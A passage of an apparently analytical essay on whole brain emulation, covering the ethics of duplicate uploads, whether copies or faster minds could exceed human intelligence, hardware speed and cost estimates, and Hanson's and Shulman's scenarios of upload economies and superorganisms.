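V(Alice, Alice, …, Alice) = V(Alice).

According to replication inferiority, the extra lives may be worth something, but less than the lives of different people would be:

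V(Alice, Alice, …, Alice) < V(Alice, Bob, …).

The case for futility depends on what produces experience. If only the pattern of information processing matters, running the same pattern twice might produce only one experience. It also isn't clear how to count the runs. Someone could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers doing the same thing, but it would be odd if that doubled the amount of experience.

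One argument that copies are inferior is that giving Alice a thousand lives and Bob none seems unfair. The usual argument from diminishing returns works less well here. People enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first because they have already eaten ten, but the eleventh Alice remembers nothing of the others, and nobody outside ever meets her.

If repeating Alice's life exactly adds nothing, repeating it with one slightly different shade of red presumably adds almost nothing. Kent imagines an AI that has to create as many good lives as possible. It might find the life that needed the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere. If its makers didn't count identical lives, it might introduce trivial variations. To prevent this, they would need a measure of how different two lives are, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

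Kent also warns that people could use such a measure to claim that some groups of human beings are too alike to count fully. He suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely different. That may not work for an enormous future population. If the range of possible lives is limited, a large enough population must include two people whose lives are almost the same.

Copies with jobs would escape some of these problems, because they would meet different people and soon have different lives. Copies that run only briefly are harder cases. A firm might run a thousand copies of a lawyer for an hour, give them nearly identical documents, and delete all but one. The firm may have killed 999 people if each copy is a separate person, as Schneider's view implies, but it has done little wrong by deleting them if near-identical lives count for almost nothing.

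Kent's thought experiment is about good lives, but replication futility is harder to accept for bad ones. If repeating a happy life adds no value, then repeating a miserable one presumably does no further harm, even if a company that has already made one upload suffer runs the same program a million more times. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable must either give up replication futility or explain why it applies only to happiness.

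## Could a population of uploads go beyond human intelligence?

An accurate upload is only as intelligent as the person it came from, and copying it adds workers without making any of them more intelligent. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) explains why emulation might produce human-level intelligence but nothing beyond it. He calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent systems, and he argues that emulation is not obviously extendible.

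### Why better copying doesn't make better minds

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from AI to AI+ in three steps:

1. If people produce AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend that method.
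3. Extending it will give them AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers's counterexample is ordinary reproduction, which regularly produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent.

Emulation has a similar limit. A crude model of Jane's brain that can't form memories becomes more intelligent when engineers add plasticity. But once the model thinks as well as Jane does, correcting its remaining errors only makes it more like Jane. Machine learning doesn't have this limit, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

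Chalmers still expects uploads to help. They might do research quickly or in large groups, people might edit them to be more intelligent, and experiments on them might reveal how thinking works. He says some other method has to supplement emulation in each case.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, he adds that a method needs to be only slightly extendible to get from AI to AI+, because the more intelligent systems can then look for better methods themselves. He also says that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

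In the Manhattan Project example, a team of the same size would have to think about 160 million times as fast to do five years of work in one second. But much of the original project was building reactors and separating uranium, which would still take months or years however quickly the physicists thought.

### Would a faster mind be a smarter one?

Bostrom (1997) asked in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message, whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if sped up enough. Sandberg replied that speed increases only "quantitative intelligence", the number of problems a mind can solve in a given time, and not "qualitative intelligence", the ability to find good solutions. An uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Hal Finney, another contributor, had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long they thought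 about it.

Bostrom's message also contains the start of an argument for the other side. Anyone of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper can carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, so a fast enough person could run a superintelligent program and read out its answers. But somebody would have to write that program first, and a computer could then run it without the person.

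Finney's claim is hard to test because nobody has had a thousand years to think about physics. Extra time does help with some problems. A student who can't follow a proof in an hour may understand it after a month, which would take about 44 minutes at a thousand times human speed. An upload running at that speed would also gain experience sooner, fitting a forty-year career into about two weeks. But it still wouldn't solve a problem in those two weeks that it wouldn't have solved in forty years at human speed.

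In 2010, Chalmers stipulated that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. In 2012 he accepted that the boundary between the two is hard to draw, as his Manhattan Project example suggests. He proposed distinguishing faster running from better algorithms, then choosing which to call "intelligence". Whichever we choose, a population of uploads could finish far more work than we can even if none of them could grasp an idea that no human can.

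Some writers overlook this difference. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, call it "inevitable" that emulation will lead to superintelligence, because an upload would have infallible memory, great speed and probably internet access. But they also assume that the upload would be indistinguishable from the original brain, in which case it would forget things as the original did. Internet access wouldn't set it apart either, since people already look things up online. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* begins with copies that think very fast and soon calls them "hypersmart". A population of fast uploads could still be dangerous, since people might be unable to keep up with it even if none of its members was unusually clever.

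### How fast could uploads run?

Supporters of uploading have often hoped that uploads would run at hundreds or thousands of times human speed. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload with a robot body 7 millimetres tall could live about 260 times as fast as we do. It would use about 16 watts of power and glow. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes uploads that typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, uploads would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to talk without noticeable delays.

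*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* gives a much lower limit of about five times human speed for an upload running on a cluster of today's AI chips. It assumes that one upload needs the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the state of every synapse must fit in their memory. Each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At each step, a chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its neurons.

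| Speed compared with a person | Time available for each step | What fits into that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | Everything, with time to spare |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | The neurons, with 9 microseconds left for synapses and messages between chips |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | Not even the neurons |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | About one round trip across the network |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels only 30 metres |

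Doubling the number of chips would halve the time each one spends on its neurons but also double the cost. At a hundred times human speed, more chips wouldn't help, because sending one message and getting a reply would take the whole time step.

The limit applies to existing chips and networks. Hanson assumes hardware designed for emulation, and his 1994 figure relies on molecular-scale mechanical computers. Biological neurons are slow compared with electronics, so special hardware might eventually run uploads much faster than a cluster can. But nobody has built such hardware, and a plan that needs thousandfold speed soon after the first upload can't rely on it.

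### What an hour of thought would cost

At $2 an hour for each chip, the calculation for one upload is

20,000 chips × $2 per hour = $40,000 per hour.

If the upload runs at human speed, an hour of its thought costs $40,000. At five times human speed, the same hour on the chips gives five hours of thought, at $8,000 each. A skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour, so the upload is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

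Faster hardware wouldn't necessarily make thought cheaper. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. If so, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would finish its work sooner, but each subjective hour of its thought would cost as much as at human speed.

The world's supply of chips also limits the population. The next table uses the chip forecasts in djbinder's memo. The last column is the number of uploads times five, which is how many people at normal speed would do the same amount of thinking.

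| End of year | AI chips in the world (H100 equivalents) | Uploads on 1% of the chips | Uploads on all the chips | People doing the same amount of thinking as uploads on all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 9 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 50 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

One upload might need as few as 10,000 chips, which would double these populations, or as many as 40,000, which would halve them. Even the larger populations are tiny. If every AI chip in the world at the end of 2026 ran uploads, the uploads together would do about as much thinking as the staff of a large university. The chips needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

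### Could engineers compress an upload?

But engineers probably wouldn't simulate every synapse for long. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. This is roughly a thousandth of what a detailed emulation needs. If engineers could cut the upload's computing and memory by that much, running it would cost about $40 an hour instead of $40,000. An hour of its thought would then be cheaper than an hour of a skilled person's time.

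One way to do this is distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. Engineers will have plenty of data if they can train a separate network for each brain region on the signals of its neurons, but far less if they can use only what the upload says and does. djbinder guesses that a few seconds of behaviour would be fairly easy to compress, but is much less confident about compressing the way a person's memories and beliefs change over months or years.

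To learn how an upload changes over a year, engineers have to run the full version for a year of its own time. At five times human speed, this takes 73 days, costs about $70 million, and produces one example of one person's year. A hundred examples would cost about $7 billion. If uploads are conscious, collecting this training data would also mean putting a hundred copies of somebody through a year of life.

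Compression may also turn an emulation of Jane into a simulation, because a network trained to imitate her doesn't follow the same internal rule as her brain. If the network were more intelligent than Jane, that would be due to machine learning, which Chalmers already regards as extendible.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

If uploads become cheap, Hanson expects employers to want many of them. In his 1994 essay, he imagines an offer to pay for copying an uploaded contract lawyer. She may agree if she thinks the copy will earn enough to have a life worth living, and the copy could even start out in debt for its own hardware. Uploads who reason this way will keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest level they are willing to accept. Because only a few uploads need to be willing, a large share of all contract lawyers might end up as copies of one woman.

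In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts very low wages. He estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. Copies of about 1,000 people will earn most of the income from work. He expects these copies to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Firms will train one copy thoroughly and then duplicate it, so they will pay for the training only once.

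He expects this economy to double in size every few weeks, mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to grow up. Uploads' fast thinking contributes less to the growth.

At today's prices, this process wouldn't start. An uploaded lawyer who earns $200 an hour can't repay a loan for hardware that costs $8,000 an hour. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 just to match human wages. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil found for recent decades, that would take about seven to ten years. Employers would also have to prefer uploads to AI, which gets cheaper as the same chips improve.

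Choosing the best people to copy would make the average worker much more capable, but couldn't produce anyone more capable than the best person scanned. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), doubts that employers would choose the most impressive people, and asks why they wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. A firm that wants ten million reliable clerks might well copy such people, and would probably avoid someone who kept questioning how the office worked. The resulting population would be productive but might be poor at finding new ideas.

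Hanson recognises that copies of one person think alike, which puts them at a disadvantage in creative work. If the original would never have thought of an idea, asking a thousand copies may not help much. There is also a limit to how much a large workforce can speed up a project. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order and N copies share the rest, the time needed is

T(N) = T(1) × [s + (1 − s) ÷ N].

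If 10% of a project has to be done one step at a time, a thousand copies of an upload would finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy. Running them all at five times human speed would make it about fifty times as fast if those steps consisted of thinking, but it wouldn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for cells to grow.

Hanson expects uploaded minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time they can no longer compete with younger ones. An employer could go back to an earlier copy, but it wouldn't know what the older one had learned. Both problems would make it harder for an upload to keep growing wiser by running at high speed for a long time.

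### Copies that act as one organisation

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks related copies could cooperate far more closely than people do. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. For example, a firm could save an uploaded accountant when she is rested and working at her best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that saved state, let it do the work and then delete it, so that every task went to someone fresh. Shulman estimates that this might increase productivity severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour.

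The method needs uploads who don't mind being deleted. Shulman suggests that some people would see it as losing a few hours of memory, since another copy would carry on. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. He expects competition to favour such uploads, because those who insisted on staying alive would cost more to employ.

Shared values could also let a superorganism spend less effort policing its members. Shulman describes a government that staffs its army, police and civil service with copies of one thoroughly tested upload. The government replaces each copy after a short time, before new experiences can change the copy's loyalties. He thinks this could help countries enforce a treaty on dangerous technology but could also make a dictatorship permanent.

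Hanson replied on his blog in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that workers trained from the same copy would cooperate somewhat more easily, but sees little reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. Natural selection and human institutions have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, an upload could agree before copying that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

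Hanson's strongest objection is that nobody knows how to merge what separate copies learn into one mind. Suppose a thousand copies of an engineer each spend a month on a different part of an aircraft. If the firm then deletes 999 of them, it loses most of their experience, and if it keeps them all, their loyalties and opinions may drift apart. The copies could share what they learned through reports and meetings, as people in human organisations already do. Shulman's method therefore works best for short tasks that teach the worker nothing worth keeping. Hanson himself expects uploads to do most of their work through short-lived copies, but he puts the saving at only a factor of two or three.

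A superorganism might still do things that no individual could, as large companies and research teams do now. Its advantages would be lower costs and better coordination. Each member would think roughly as well as the original person did on a good day.

### Teaching and editing

Shulman also proposes using copies to improve the minds themselves. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies of one upload by different methods, test them, keep the best and use them to start the next round. It could experiment in the same way with changes that imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. He expects most of these changes to damage the upload or make it mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

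Better teaching would bring out more of what a brain can already do. A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that what is true of designing machines might also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of the intelligence explosion, in which training someone better than any existing teacher at training teachers would lead to a "teaching explosion". But he points out that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may make each improvement smaller than the last. Shulman's educational experiments would run into the same limits.

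Editing an upload could change the limits of its intelligence. An emulated brain doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so engineers could add neurons. They could also expand its working memory or alter its learning rules. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the greatest intelligence possible. Editing is therefore the change to uploads most likely to produce a mind more intelligent than any human's. Hanson is more cautious in *The Age of Em*, where engineers understand the brain too poorly to make more than a limited set of small adjustments.

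Trial and error would also be expensive at first. Testing whether an edited upload can learn a difficult subject might take 160 hours of thought, about a working month. At $8,000 an hour, each trial would cost roughly $1.3 million. A thousand trials would cost $1.3 billion, and running the thousand at once would take half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 for 32 hours. A million trials would cost $1.3 trillion. A month might also be too short to reveal paranoia or depression that developed slowly. Each failure could be a person harmed by the experimenters. Shulman warns that competition might push firms to adopt edits that increased both productivity and the risk of insanity.

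If some edits worked, the improved uploads could look for better ones. Chalmers says that an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of uploads made the next one 10% more intelligent, then after 25 generations the newest would be nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale people were using. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation would ever be more than about 21% above the original. Nobody has edited an upload, so there is no evidence about which pattern uploads would follow.

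### Uploads as AI researchers

Uploads could also design a better kind of machine instead of modifying their own minds. This fits Chalmers's argument well, because researchers of ordinary human intelligence can invent an extendible method. If AI had been too hard for the world's existing researchers, adding thousands more might have been enough to build it.

Running uploads as researchers would be a poor use of today's hardware. A hundred uploaded researchers running at five times human speed would do the thinking of 500 people. They would occupy 2 million chips and cost $4 million an hour, while 500 human researchers at $200 an hour each would cost $100,000 an hour. The uploads would also occupy chips that could otherwise run AI experiments. A laboratory would choose uploads only if it couldn't hire enough people of the same ability and had no AI that could do the work. The second condition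 will be hard to meet if AGI comes first, as djbinder expects.

A single upload might still be worth studying. Chalmers suggests in his 2012 reply that researchers could build an emulation with little theoretical understanding and work out the theory later, because emulations are easy to experiment on. They could switch off one group of neurons, watch what changed, restore the saved version and try another group, which nobody can do with a living brain. If they learned how the brain reasons, they could build a new machine on the same principles and improve it without having to keep the rest of a person's mind working.
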